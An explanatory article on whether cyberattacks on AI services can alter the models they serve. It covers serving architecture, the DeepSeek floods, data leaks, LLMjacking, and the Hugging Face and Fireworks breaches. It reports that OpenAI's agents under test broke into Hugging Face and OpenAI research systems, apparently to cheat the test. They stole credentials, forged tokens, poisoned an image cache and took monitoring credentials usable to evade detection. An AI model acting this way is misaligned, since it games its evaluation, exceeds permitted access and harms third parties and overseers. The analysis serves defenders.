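# Can a cyberattack on an AI company's service leave its model compromised?

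## What runs when an AI service answers, and what can be compromised

An AI service such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a language model and its serving infrastructure (the machines, software, accounts and networks that deliver the model's answers to users). The model turns an input into an answer using its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training and unchanged since. The company stores the weights in a checkpoint, a file or set of files that records their values at one moment.

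A cyberattack on an AI company can change the model that answers its users, but only if the attacker gains write access to a part of the service that affects the answers. Write access means permission to change a file, a setting or a program. Attackers can do plenty of damage without it. They can take a service offline without logging in to anything, or steal a copy of the model's weights without changing them.

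### From the question to the answer

Suppose a user asks a chat app whether she can take ibuprofen with her antibiotic. The app is the front end. It signs her in, displays her past chats and sends the new message to the company's gateway. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway of this kind, which authenticates the caller, enforces usage limits and content rules, and bills by the token (a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes).

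The app may belong to a company other than the AI company. For example, a pharmacy chain can build an assistant on a rented model. The chain writes the instructions and supplies the documents, while the AI company runs the gateway and everything behind it. A break-in at the chain would ordinarily affect only the chain's customers.

Behind the gateway, a router picks the machines to handle each request. A popular model runs in many copies at once. *Simple is Better* (2026) describes a set-up in which a scheduler spreads requests over serving instances, each with its own copy of the weights, and a provider may run several clusters of these instances for the same model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that Claude runs on three makes of chip, that one copy of a model spans tens of chips or more, and that routing is "sticky", so a user's follow-up questions tend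 to go to the same server as the first. Two people who ask the same thing in the same minute may therefore get their answers from different machines, and a problem on one machine can affect one person without affecting the other.

Before the model receives a question, software combines it with other text. The system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions, goes before the user's message in every conversation. The software also adds earlier turns of the chat and any documents the app has looked up, and a small program called the chat template turns all of this into the exact text that the model receives. An app that uses tools does this more than once. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes eight stages, in which the app finds out which tools are available, sends the model a combined prompt, runs the tools that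 the model's reply calls for, and builds a final prompt from the results. All of this text reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens. As Zhou and colleagues point out, current models enforce no boundary within that sequence between the operator's instructions, the user's words and a stranger's web page. Anyone who can edit any of this text therefore has some influence on the answer.

When a server starts, it loads the weights from the checkpoint into the memory of its GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic. In a test in *FluxMoE* (2026), the weights of the openly published model Mixtral-8x7B filled 94 of the 173.9 gigabytes on four GPUs. The server runs the whole prompt through the model and then produces the answer one token at a time. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a separate piece of code, the sampler, draws one. Anthropic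 restricts the draw to the most likely tokens, typically those that together make up 99 or 99.9 per cent of the probability. A fault in routing or sampling is enough to spoil answers, as happened to some Claude users in August and September 2025 because of a set of bugs, with no attacker involved.

Output filters then check the text and may block it, and the service logs the exchange. Google's *Risks*, a catalogue of threats to AI systems, lists these logs among the places private data can leak from.

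### Inference reads the weights, training changes them

Everything in the ibuprofen example is inference, the running of a finished model. During inference, the weights in GPU memory work as a read-only store, according to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026): the server loads them once, reads them on every pass through the model and never modifies them. One deployment may answer millions of requests with the same weights. This is how the software normally behaves, but an intruder who controls the machine could still write to that memory.

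Inference does write temporary data. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes how, for each token in the conversation, the model's attention layers (the parts that relate tokens to one another) store two sets of numbers, called keys and values, in a cache. This way, the server doesn't have to recalculate the whole conversation for each new token. Servers often keep the cache after the answer is finished, in case a later request opens with the same text.

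A flood of requests therefore fills the cache without changing the model's weights. In the serving engines that *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) models, a full cache forces the engine to interrupt some requests and free their memory. The engine must then recompute or reload the lost data before it can resume them. Users see delays and error messages, but the same model answers once the overload passes.

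A hostile conversation doesn't change the model either. A user may talk a model into breaking its rules, but the text that did it stays in that conversation, and the next user's conversation starts from the same weights without it. If the app saves notes about a user, the effect may carry over into that user's later chats. The more serious exception is a request that exploits a flaw in the serving software to run the attacker's program on the server. Google mentions such flaws in TorchServe, a widely used tool for serving models. This kind of attack is a break-in, and it puts at risk whatever the server has permission to change.

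Training deliberately changes a model's weights. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists its stages as data preparation, pre-training, post-training, and then evaluation and improvement after release. During training, the system regularly saves checkpoints, and the company chooses one to release as the next model.

Users' chats can become training data. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, further training on people's conversations improves ChatGPT, unless they opt out. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* adds that the company doesn't train on business or API content by default, and that a consumer's opt-out covers only new conversations. A conversation can therefore affect a later model only if the company selects it, trains on it and releases the resulting model.

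That loop can be short. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI model called Composer, collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint and converts their reactions into reward signals. It then adjusts all the model's weights, tests the result for regressions and, if the tests go well, deploys the new checkpoint. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the whole cycle takes about five hours. A user of such a product can therefore use several versions of the model in a day without any attack, so a change in its answers after a breach is weak evidence of tampering.

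Some providers also offer fine-tuning, which lets customers upload examples to train their own version of a model. This changes the model's weights by design, and Zhou and colleagues note that such access can turn a single breach of the model's rules into a lasting property.

### Stop, read, write

An attacker can stop any of these parts from working, read what is in it, or write to it. Security engineers say that stopping a part damages its availability, reading it damages its confidentiality, and writing to it damages its integrity. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, a US government standard, describes a loss of confidentiality as unauthorized disclosure and integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction.

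Computer systems usually divide permissions along the same lines. An account that can download a checkpoint may not be allowed to replace it, and an outsider can flood the service with traffic without having an account. But an attacker who steals an administrator's credentials may be able to copy the checkpoint, replace it and disrupt the service.

Here, a system has integrity if nobody has changed it without authority. Writing about AI also uses the word in a looser sense. NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, counts as an integrity violation any deliberate interference that makes a predictive system perform wrongly in the way the attacker wants. That includes altering a stop sign so that a car's camera misreads it, even though every file in the car is intact. NIST also leaves attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to ordinary cybersecurity. But the incident a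 company has to report is often a break-in at the platform, so the AI taxonomies have to be supplemented with older cybersecurity terms.

Crossing the three actions with the parts of the service gives the following.

| Part | Stopping it | Reading it | Writing to it | After a write: do answers change, for whom, for how long? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and front end | Users can't sign in or send messages | Exposes account details and saved chats | Alters messages or answers on their way through | What users see can change, for users of that app or site, until the operator restores it |
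| Gateway and router | Requests fail or wait | Exposes traffic as it passes | Sends requests to another model or a wrongly configured server | Yes, for the requests it diverts, until someone corrects the routing |
| System prompt and chat template | Requests fail, or run without the operator's instructions | Exposes the instructions | Puts new instructions into every conversation | Yes, for everyone whose messages pass through them, until the operator restores the text |
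| Stored checkpoint | Running servers carry on; new ones can't start | Gives the attacker a copy of the model | Replaces or edits the weights | Not until a server loads the file; then for everyone that server answers, until the company reloads a trusted copy |
| Weights in GPU memory | One instance fails and others take its load | Gives the attacker a copy of the model | Edits the weights in use | Yes, at once, for users whose requests reach that instance, until it reloads its weights |
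| Temporary cache | Answers slow down | Exposes conversations in progress | Corrupts the working notes | Yes, for the conversations that use those notes, until the server discards them |
| Serving software and sampler | No answers | Exposes code and settings | Changes how the server runs the model or picks tokens | Yes, for users of the servers that run the altered code, until the company reinstalls it |
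| Output filters | The service blocks everything or lets everything through, depending on its design | Shows an attacker what to avoid | Passes forbidden text or replaces harmless text | The model's output stays the same but users see something else, until the company resets the filter |
| Logs | The company loses its record of events | Exposes past conversations | Falsifies the record | No, unless the company later trains on them |
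| Training pipeline | Delays the next model | Exposes data, methods and unreleased checkpoints | Shapes the next checkpoint | Today's answers stay the same; a later model's may change, for all its users, for as long as it or its descendants are in service |

An attacker can alter a model's weights in the stored checkpoint or in GPU memory. If the checkpoint is edited, the server keeps answering from good weights until it restarts and loads the altered file, which may take days. Edits in memory take effect immediately, but a restart erases them if the checkpoint on disk is sound. A company investigating a break-in therefore has to examine both the checkpoint and the memory.

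The logs also matter because they are often the evidence of tampering. An intruder who can write to both the logs and something that affects answers can remove the traces of tampering with those answers.

### What "the model is compromised" can mean

News reports and company notices use the phrase for at least three different events.

A "compromised" model can mean one whose weights someone has stolen. Google calls this model exfiltration and notes that the size of the files is not much of an obstacle. The theft is a serious loss for the company and may help with later attacks, because the attacker can study the weights to find inputs that make the model misbehave. But the original weights are unchanged, and the service still uses them to answer users.

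It can also mean that someone changed the weights. Zhang and colleagues call this live model poisoning when the model is already in service, and they list three ways to do it: through the channel that delivers updates, the environment in which the model runs, or the registry where the company stores its models. Of the three events, this is probably the one most users have in mind, and it requires the deepest access.

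It can also mean that something around the weights has changed the model's behaviour, such as an edited system prompt, a diverted request or a tampered sampler. Whether this counts as a compromise of "the model" depends on what the model includes. Google's *SAIF risk map components* defines a model as a pairing of code and weights, so altering the model's code would alter the model. Google's catalogue of risks also includes both code and weights in its definition of tampering with a model's source, and lists tampering with the parts used to deploy the model as a separate risk. For assessing what an attack has done to a service, it is more useful to treat only the weights as the model, because the company can check them against a trusted copy but has to check prompts, routes and programs in other ways.

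The person with the ibuprofen question can't tell whether bad advice came from edited weights or from a sentence that an intruder added to the system prompt, but the company has to repair them differently. It can restore a prompt within minutes of someone noticing the change. To repair altered weights, it needs a trusted copy and has to reload every server that loaded the altered ones. After a theft, the company has nothing in the service to restore and can't get the stolen copy back.

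## Attacks that stop a service or copy its data

The simplest way to attack an AI service is a denial-of-service attack, which sends it more traffic than it can handle. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, the traffic comes from many machines at once, so the company can't stop it by blocking a single address.

### How a flood works

One common method, reflection, uses other people's servers. Many public machines on the internet, such as the time servers that computers use to set their clocks, answer short requests. The attacker sends one of these machines a request with the victim's address forged as the return address, and the machine sends its reply to the victim. If the reply is much longer than the request, which is called amplification, an attacker with a modest connection can produce a very large flood. Cloudflare, which sells protection against such attacks, stopped 935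 of them that exceeded one terabit (a trillion bits) per second in the first half of 2026. It also found that attackers were moving away from botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and towards reflection and amplification.

The other method is to send requests that look like those of real users, often through a botnet or proxies (relay machines that hide the sender). This takes less traffic because the service has to process each request. AI services are attractive targets because that processing takes a lot of computing power. Cloudflare told TechTarget, in *DeepSeek claims 'malicious attacks' disrupting AI service*, that malicious requests to a model can crowd out legitimate ones when computing power is already short.

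Neither method gives the attacker write access. To change a file on a server, an attacker has to get a program there to accept a command, and that program needs permission to make the change. Reflected traffic contains no such command. It consists of replies to requests the victim never sent, and the victim's machines discard them. Requests that imitate real users may reach the model, but they have no more permissions than any other user's requests, and inference only reads the weights.

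An attacker could use a flood of traffic to keep engineers busy during a break-in somewhere else. The attacker would still need another way in, so an investigator has to look for the break-in separately.

### DeepSeek's outage in January 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. By the following Monday, its app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's App Store. That day, the company announced on its status page that it was temporarily limiting registrations because of "large-scale malicious attacks". Existing users could log in as usual, according to The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*. TechTarget later reported that the disruption lasted several days.

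The best public measurements come from NSFOCUS, a security company that sells DDoS protection. Its report *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025) lists attacks on DeepSeek's chat system and on its API, which other companies' programs use to access the model. All times are in China Standard Time.

| Start | Target | Average length | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January, 23:21:31 | Chat system (60.204.193.34) | Over 1 hour | Reflection from time servers and from devices that announce themselves on a network |
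| 25 January, 11:18:21 | Chat system (60.204.193.34) | Over 1 hour | As above |
| 25 January, 15:33:31 | API (1.94.179.165) | 35 minutes | Reflection from time servers and from Memcached, a data-caching program |
| 26 January, 13:12:44 | API (1.94.179.165) | 35 minutes | As above |
| 27 January, 18:09:45 | API (1.94.179.165) | 35 minutes | As above |
| 28 January, 13:12:56 and 15:01:44 | Main site, API and chat system | Over 30 minutes | Reflection from time servers and directory servers, among others |

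DeepSeek confirmed the attacks at 00:06 on 28 January, which was still Monday in Europe and America. It also moved its main domain to a new IP address, and the next attacks came about thirteen hours after the announcement. NSFOCUS takes the attackers' quick adjustment as a sign of a professional team. That seems to overstate the skill required, since anyone can find a website's new address by looking up its name again, as a browser does.

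NSFOCUS also traced the traffic to the United States (20 per cent), the United Kingdom (17 per cent) and Australia (9 per cent), and referred to overseas attackers. But in a reflection attack, the traffic comes from machines that the attacker has tricked into replying, so their location is poor evidence of where the attacker is.

The measured attacks don't fully explain the outage either. At their average lengths they add up to roughly five hours over nine days, yet the API platform was still unavailable at 19:00 on 28 January. There were probably other attacks. Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025) reports that XLab, another Chinese security firm, saw many proxy requests on 28 January. On 30 January, XLab saw at least two botnets join in and attack commands rise more than a hundredfold. Global Times is a Chinese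 state-run newspaper and was relaying the firm's claims. In Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up*, XLab dates the first suspected proxy attacks to 3 January, more than two weeks before R1 came out.

Researchers at the security company Trend Micro told TechTarget that a surge in DeepSeek's popularity could also have caused the same trouble, but that they couldn't confirm the cause without more detail.

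DeepSeek specified neither the kind of attack nor the attackers, and it didn't answer questions from The Record or TechTarget. The evidence that this was a flood of traffic therefore comes from outside measurements and from DeepSeek's decision to limit registrations, which can reduce load but would do little against an intruder already inside. On that evidence, the attacks gave nobody a way to change R1. Outsiders can't rule out a break-in that DeepSeek didn't disclose, but nothing in the traffic that NSFOCUS and XLab measured points to one.

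### The open database

That same week, on Wednesday 29 January, the cloud-security firm Wiz announced that it had found a DeepSeek database on the public internet with no password (Fortune, 2025). Someone could have accessed DeepSeek's data without flooding the service with traffic.

Wiz had first listed about 30 of DeepSeek's subdomains, most of which looked harmless. It then checked for less common entry points and found two open ports (numbered channels through which a machine accepts connections) that led to a database running on ClickHouse, a program companies often use to store and search logs. Any visitor could run commands on the database through a web page. Wiz requested a list of its tables and found one, called log_stream, with more than a million entries going back to 6 January. The entries included users' chats in plain text, secret keys, and details of how the company's systems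 were structured internally.

Wiz describes full control over database operations, which would ordinarily let visitors change and delete entries as well as read them. But the entries were a log, which servers add to as they work and don't normally read back to answer the next question. Rewriting all million entries would have falsified DeepSeek's records without changing R1's answers.

Wiz thought an intruder might also have been able to read passwords and other files from the server itself, depending on how DeepSeek had configured ClickHouse, and then use them to get into other machines. For ethical reasons, Wiz didn't try this and ran no intrusive queries beyond listing what was there, so its warning doesn't establish that a path to the model existed. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it. Wiz doesn't say whether anyone else had found it first, and neither Wiz nor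 NSFOCUS has published anything connecting it with the DDoS attacks.

### A theft at a supplier

Data about an AI company's users can also leak from a vendor that has no role in running the model. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics firm, to study how people used the website where developers manage their API accounts. In November 2025, an attacker got into part of Mixpanel's systems and exported a dataset. The attack began with a fraudulent text message, according to *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025).

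Mixpanel noticed the intrusion on 9 November and gave OpenAI a copy of the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI told the public the next day. The dataset may have contained users' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers, operating systems, referring websites, and account or organisation IDs. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) states that the theft exposed no chats, API requests, passwords, API keys, payment details, government IDs or session tokens, which are temporary credentials that keep a user signed in.

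OpenAI first described the people affected as API users. On 19 December it said that a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help-centre tickets or logged in to the developer site were also affected, so early press reports that mention only API users are incomplete.

This attacker read data and, as far as OpenAI could find, affected nothing outside Mixpanel. The data went only from users' browsers to Mixpanel, and a copy of it doesn't give anyone access to OpenAI's servers. A different attack on Mixpanel could have done more harm to integrity. Analytics firms usually provide code that runs in the visitor's browser, so an intruder who altered that code might have changed what people saw on the developer site, but still could not have reached the model's weights.

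The stolen details are mainly useful for phishing, which means tricking people into handing over their credentials. An email that quotes a developer's real account number is more convincing, and criminals want developers' paid access to models. OpenAI warned its users about phishing and stopped using Mixpanel.

### Stealing the use of a model

An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request so that the AI company knows which customer to bill. Anyone who has the key can use the model at that customer's expense. Sysdig, a cloud-security company, calls such unauthorised use LLMjacking and says it emerged in May 2024.

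Two and a half years later, LLMjacking had become a trade. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with its incident-response business Mandiant, describes attacks that cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the thieves. The victims were mostly customers of AI services, such as banks, retailers and transport firms.

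Thieves find keys that people have accidentally published in source code or left in the part of an app that runs on the user's own device. One group collected keys from public code repositories and tested them with requests too small to trigger the victim's alarms. Another set up a fake portal that persuaded visitors to paste in data containing an active access token, which let the thieves in without a password. In another case, an attacker found an exposed dashboard for an AI agent belonging to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and prompted the agent to reveal a key. The attacker used the key for about three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of model credits, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*.

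Some groups only break in, while others, which Google calls LLM Mixers, resell the access. One reseller, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claims are the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, and Google believes Jet Night can only make a profit at its price by using stolen keys. One of its suppliers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). The average of about two dollars a call suggests long prompts to expensive models. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes another case, in which a botnet made millions of calls in about 24 hours before the victim's credentials stopped working.

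Even if the bill is large, the thief has only sent prompts and received answers, as the customer was entitled to do. This doesn't change the model for the victim or anyone else. The thief may use up the victim's quota, and the victim's own apps may then stop working. People who buy stolen access send their questions and receive their answers through a criminal's server, so the criminal could alter the text or substitute a cheaper model.

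### When stolen credentials allow changes

According to Biometric Update, an ordinary API key lets a thief use a paid model's quota, while a credential for a code repository or cloud account may give access to source code, stored data and computing infrastructure. If the account has permission to change those things, the thief can change them too.

In several cases, LLMjackers switched on AI services that the victim had switched off. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes others who created new API keys and set up their own publicly reachable servers inside a victim's cloud account.

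The attackers also used weak credentials to get stronger ones. Some service accounts, which companies create for programs rather than people, can issue temporary credentials for other accounts. An intruder who stole the key to one could issue credentials for a more powerful account, then use that account to copy the company's stored passwords and keys. One attacker exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway that routes requests to AI models, to turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials. A gateway administrator can typically decide which model receives a request, so this attacker may have been able to change the answers that the victim's staff or customers received. Help Net Security mentions no attacker who did so, and the motive in these cases was money. Any such damage would also have been limited to the victim's own apps, since a customer's credentials don't ordinarily give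 access to the AI company's checkpoints.

The same theft is more serious at a company that runs models for others. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that one such company, Fireworks AI, lost secrets of this kind in October 2026.

Some credentials are used to show that software is genuine. On 31 March 2026, an automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a widely used code library. The process had access to the certificate with which OpenAI signs its Mac apps, including ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that the malicious code had probably failed to take the certificate, partly because of when it ran. With the certificate, a thief could have signed a fake ChatGPT app and tried to get people to install it. The app might then have shown them altered answers that appeared to come from OpenAI, even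 though the model on OpenAI's servers was unchanged.

After someone steals credentials, a company has to find out what each one allowed and what the thief did with it. Cancelling a credential prevents further use but doesn't reverse earlier changes. One of the intruders that Google and Mandiant investigated had created a backdoor account (a hidden way back in) and disguised it as an internal tool for reducing bills. Unless the victim also found that account, the intruder could have kept using it after the victim cancelled the original credential.

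## Break-ins at companies that host models

An intruder who has broken into a company that stores or runs models still has some way to go before anyone's answers change. Starting from a first foothold, the intruder has to:

1. run code on one of the company's machines;
2. obtain credentials for other machines and services;
3. gain write access to the store of checkpoints, or to the deployment system, which tells each server what to run;
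4. replace something there, such as a checkpoint or the serving software;
5. get the servers to load the replacement;
6. escape the company's checks for long enough to matter.

Attackers often get their code running on a hosting company's servers by uploading a file. Companies that host models routinely accept files from strangers, and a flaw in the program that opens a file can let the file carry commands. Attackers then tend to get credentials quickly, because programs need credentials to work and commonly keep them in environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts. Code running inside the program can read those variables.

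Write access to the checkpoint store is harder to get if the company has divided permissions sensibly, because only the process that releases new models needs it. An intruder could then take over a hundred serving machines and edit the weights in their memory without being able to change the stored file.

The deployment system is the other target. Many companies use Kubernetes, a program that starts, stops and restarts software across a group of machines. It runs software from container images, which are packaged copies of a program with everything the program needs. An intruder with an administrator's rights can point the servers at a different image or checkpoint and restart them, without waiting for them to restart for some other reason.

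The replacement also has to work, because engineers would restore the old checkpoint if the new one crashed the server or produced gibberish. A working replacement can still fail a check, such as a comparison of the file's hash (a short value that changes if any bit of the file does) with the value on record. But some checks only establish that a change came from an authorised account, and an attacker with a stolen credential can pass those. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes a criminal group that takes tokens from the memory of automated build machines and uses them to publish altered software packages, which then pass automated trust checks.

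### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where people publish and download models and datasets. If an intruder altered a model there, the harm would mostly happen on the machines of those who downloaded it afterward, which could include companies that serve open models to customers. Copies downloaded before the change would not be affected.

In July 2026, AI agents (models that run commands and use tools) broke into Hugging Face's production systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking skill. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a passage of Hugging Face's timeline in which the company concludes that the agents were trying to cheat on the test. Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find the solutions.

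The break-in at Hugging Face began with the dataset preview, which shows visitors the first rows of a dataset. Machines called dataset workers open the uploaded files to produce it. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an agent uploaded a file on 11 July that made a worker return its own environment variables in the preview, including production credentials. About eleven and a half hours later, another crafted dataset got a worker to run a command. The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers and took full control of at least one of the production machines that the workers ran on.

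They then collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories, databases and internal messaging. One credential let them list about 54 Kubernetes destinations and gave them administrator-level access to a cluster, though OpenAI describes that access as read-only at this stage. They went from running code on a single worker to having administrative access in several clusters in less than 13 hours. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that this speed was what was really new, because it makes ordinary weaknesses more damaging for the defender.

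By the second of the six steps, then, the agents had nearly everything an intruder could want. Their write access was patchier.

The most direct way to alter a model was to use an exposed access token, which didn't require a break-in. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write permission. Someone who holds such a token can generally change whatever the user can, which may include models the user has published. OpenAI reports that agents used exposed user tokens to create repositories and upload files, but it doesn't report that they edited anyone's model.

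The agents created their own pods in Hugging Face's clusters. One pod, in a sandbox cluster, had the host machine's file system attached, so code in the pod could reach files outside it. OpenAI concludes that the agents were able to modify Hugging Face's computing infrastructure. It doesn't say what else ran in those clusters, so it's unclear whether the agents could have reached a deployed model.

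The agents also downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July they modified one of them and opened a draft pull request, a proposed change that awaits approval. This triggered the repository's automated tests, which ran code that sent a signal out over the network. Nobody merged or released the change. If it had gone into the software that handles model files, it could have affected far more people than the theft of 14 tokens.

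The agents used Hugging Face's own signing material to forge a read token for its internal large-file storage service, then downloaded a private 731-megabyte file. OpenAI doesn't say whether the same material could also sign write tokens, which might have let the agents change stored files.

### How Hugging Face concluded that its models were unchanged

Three days after the last of this activity, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had "found no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (apps that users host on the site). The company gave a stronger assurance about its container images and published packages, which it described as "verified clean".

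"Verified" implies that somebody examined the images and packages, perhaps by comparing them with known good builds. "No evidence" implies only that nobody had noticed signs of tampering, and a company would also say this if it hadn't looked at the files. Hugging Face's disclosure describes no method for either claim. The claims differ because the company builds its own packages and can rebuild them, while strangers upload the models and change them all the time, so a changed model file is not in itself suspicious.

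The disclosure explains how the company reconstructed the intrusion. It collected more than 17,000 recorded events and had AI models sort them, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Commercial models refused the job because the logs were full of attack commands, so the team ran GLM-5.2, an openly published model, on its own machines. The technical timeline of 27 July put the count at about 17,600 actions in 6,280 groups. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily totals, including 7,677 actions on 11 July.

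A reconstruction like this supports the claim about models to the extent that the log is complete and the investigators know which credentials the intruder held. A change made with a stolen user token can look like the user's own edit. When OpenAI sent Hugging Face the credentials it had found on 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face may not have known about the others when it published its disclosure four days earlier.

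OpenAI's August report strengthened the case because it came from the attacker's side. OpenAI had the intruder's own records, which victims of a break-in rarely see, and it engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. The report is detailed enough to mention a draft pull request that nobody merged, and it lists no change to a published model. OpenAI had a reason to play down the damage, but a false statement would have been risky because Hugging Face held logs of the same events.

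The agents' behaviour supports the same conclusion. Altering a public model wouldn't have helped them find test answers. Most of their actions failed. An employee who worked on the timeline told Fortune (2026) that every destructive command the agents sent to the cloud services was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out.

According to OpenAI, the agents "repurposed" a public dataset repository to store private data they had taken, which doesn't quite fit Hugging Face's assurance about datasets. OpenAI doesn't say whose repository it was. The agents tampered with a public dataset if the repository belonged to someone else, but not if one of them had created it.

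The break-ins very likely did not change any public model. This judgement is based on two companies' logs and on the agents' goals, since neither company has described a check of the model files.

### OpenAI's own research systems

The agents also attacked the research systems on which OpenAI was testing them, and in one respect they got further there than at Hugging Face. OpenAI kept a store of software packages and container images for its experiments. Starting on 9 July, an agent tried to put its own image in the store's cache under a trusted image's name, and it eventually succeeded. A test machine that requested the trusted image could then have received and run the agent's version. In terms of the six steps, the agent had replaced something, but OpenAI found no evidence that any machine had loaded it.

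On 19 July, agents gained administrator rights over a cluster in the research environment and read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI stored them. Some were credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and these could have helped an intruder escape detection. An alert from that tool started the investigation that day. Responders then removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and began rebuilding the cluster.

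OpenAI states that the activity had no impact on customer data or on the functionality or availability of its products. That doesn't rule out changes to a model's weights, because a model with hidden behaviour can work normally for almost everyone. Stronger evidence against tampering is that all the intrusions OpenAI describes took place in the research environment, and that it reports no access to the systems that serve ChatGPT. However, it names only a few of the 956 secrets and doesn't say whether any of them gave access to stored model checkpoints.

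The report says that by 23 July, OpenAI had locked down the weights of the family of research models that carried out most of the attack. It found and shut down one more checkpoint on 29 July. It also moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their old locations and began changing the keys that protect them. These containment steps stop people and programs from running or copying a dangerous model. OpenAI doesn't report checking those weights, or the weights of the models it serves to the public, for alterations.

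### Fireworks AI, October 2026

Fireworks AI runs models for more than 10,000 customers, including the workplace software company Notion and the code-editor company Cursor. It also trains models for customers. If an intruder replaced a model on Fireworks' servers, people using those customers' products would get the altered model's answers, even if they had never heard of Fireworks.

Fireworks discovered the first of two breaches on 6 October. Somebody had used internal company credentials to read the environment variables of evaluation jobs (runs that test a model) in a limited number of customer accounts. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Fireworks said at first that it had found no evidence of access to models, training data or queries.

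About a month later, on 9 November, Fireworks announced that its investigation had found effects on customers' account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, on "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, connects these findings with the early October breach. A first notice that finds "no evidence" reflects an investigation that has barely started, and this one turned out to be wrong about models.

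The second breach began on 23 October with a security incident at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day, according to the notice that Greig quotes, an intruder reached those machines and ran "an unauthorized workload", which exposed more customer data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the intruder had accessed tens of thousands of files. Fireworks linked the early October breach to a criminal group but hasn't said who was behind the later one.

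Reports on the two breaches tend to say that model weights were "affected". Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, uses the German equivalent, and Fireworks' own word, according to Bloomberg, is "impacted". Either word could mean that someone copied the weights or changed them. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese summary of Fireworks' notice, lists unfinished model weights among the data that the intruders accessed and took, which would make this theft.

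Altering an unfinished model wouldn't have changed the answers people were getting in October, because unfinished models aren't in use yet. It could have mattered later, because training would have continued from the altered weights. Fireworks hasn't said whether the intruders could write to the places where it keeps unfinished models.

杨 reports that Fireworks had found no evidence of leaked prompts or outputs from its inference service, which runs models for users. That finding concerns confidentiality, not whether the models were altered. Fireworks also reported that it had seen no further successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after 25 October. "Further" suggests that the intruder had been in such systems before that date, and an intruder might be able to reach a served model from them.

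Fireworks lists sensible remedies. It replaced credentials, removed excess permissions, narrowed the connections between its networks, moved training jobs into an isolated environment and improved its logging. But in the published accounts of its notice, Fireworks does not say that it compared the models it serves with trusted copies. That check would have been feasible, at least for the open models, whose original weights anyone can download.

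### What the breach did to Uber and Notion

Uber is notifying nearly 150,000 drivers that someone stole their personal data, including names, addresses, dates of birth and driving-licence numbers, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. The theft's only connection to models is that Uber had shared the data with a company that runs them.

Notion is the more instructive case because it used Fireworks both to classify conversations for Insights, a feature that shows businesses how their staff use AI, and to serve open models inside Notion's product. UA.NEWS's *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* reports that Fireworks notified Notion on the evening of 2 November, and that Notion believed at first that only synthetic test data was involved. Notion cut the connection the next morning and deleted its files at Fireworks. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that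 the intruders might have taken real customer records. By 8 November, Notion had confirmed that they had taken transcripts of Notion AI chats from the Insights feature. Fewer than 1 per cent of workspaces were involved.

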